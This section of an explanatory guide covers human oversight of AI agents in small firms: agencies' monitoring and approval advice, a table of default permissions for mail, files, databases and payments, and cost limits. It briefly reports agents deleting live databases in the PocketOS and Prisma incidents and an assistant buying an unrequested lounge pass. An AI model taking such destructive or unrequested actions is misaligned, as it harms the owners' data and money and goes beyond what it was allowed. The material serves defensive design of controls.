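A small firm can't follow the agencies' advice to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes. Large organizations may struggle too, since the agencies note that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Their advice to require approval for high-impact actions is sound if the requests are rare enough for someone to read them. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged its own action as harmless could proceed without approval.

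New Business recommends that businesses make people responsible for an agent before connecting it to real systems, and give those people the power and incentive to intervene. In a three-person firm, that could simply mean that two people know how to disconnect the agent, in case one is on vacation.

### Defaults for mail, files, databases and payments

The evidence favors asking rarely, saving questions for actions that are hard to undo, and blocking the worst actions outside the model:

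| Service | Without asking | With the owner's approval | Blocked outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read what the task needs, label, write drafts | Send or forward | Permanently delete |
| Files | Read and edit in one folder that keeps old versions | Share with someone new | Open other folders, permanently delete |
| Databases | Read real data the task needs, change a test copy | Apply a tested change to the live database, using a temporary credential | Delete the database or its backups |
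| Payments | Read balances and transactions | Buy something, within a fixed total | Transfer money |

The case for read-only access is strongest for databases. The agents in the PocketOS and Prisma incidents couldn't have deleted anything if they'd had only read access to the live system.

Gmail's scope for writing drafts also allows sending, so a gateway or the agent's software has to hold each message until the owner approves it. Approving each message makes sense because a sent message is hard to take back and most people don't send hundreds a day. An agent running overnight should leave drafts for the owner to review in the morning.

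Owners can undo most editing mistakes by restoring an older version of the file, so asking them about each edit would use up attention they need for decisions about sharing. Sharing is harder to undo because someone may copy the document before the owner notices.

Requiring the user's approval is not enough to prevent unwanted purchases. In Yan's study, about a third of the people who had to approve or reject every action let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass they hadn't asked for. A prepaid card with $100 on it limits the loss to that amount even if the owner approves the wrong purchase, as long as the agent can't also use store credit or another saved card.

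These defaults fit the approval budget. If half of the assistant's 12 daily writes are drafts, labels and edits in the shared folder, the owner has six requests left to read, which takes two minutes at 20 seconds each. Nobody has tested the defaults as a set, though, and the right ones depend on the task.
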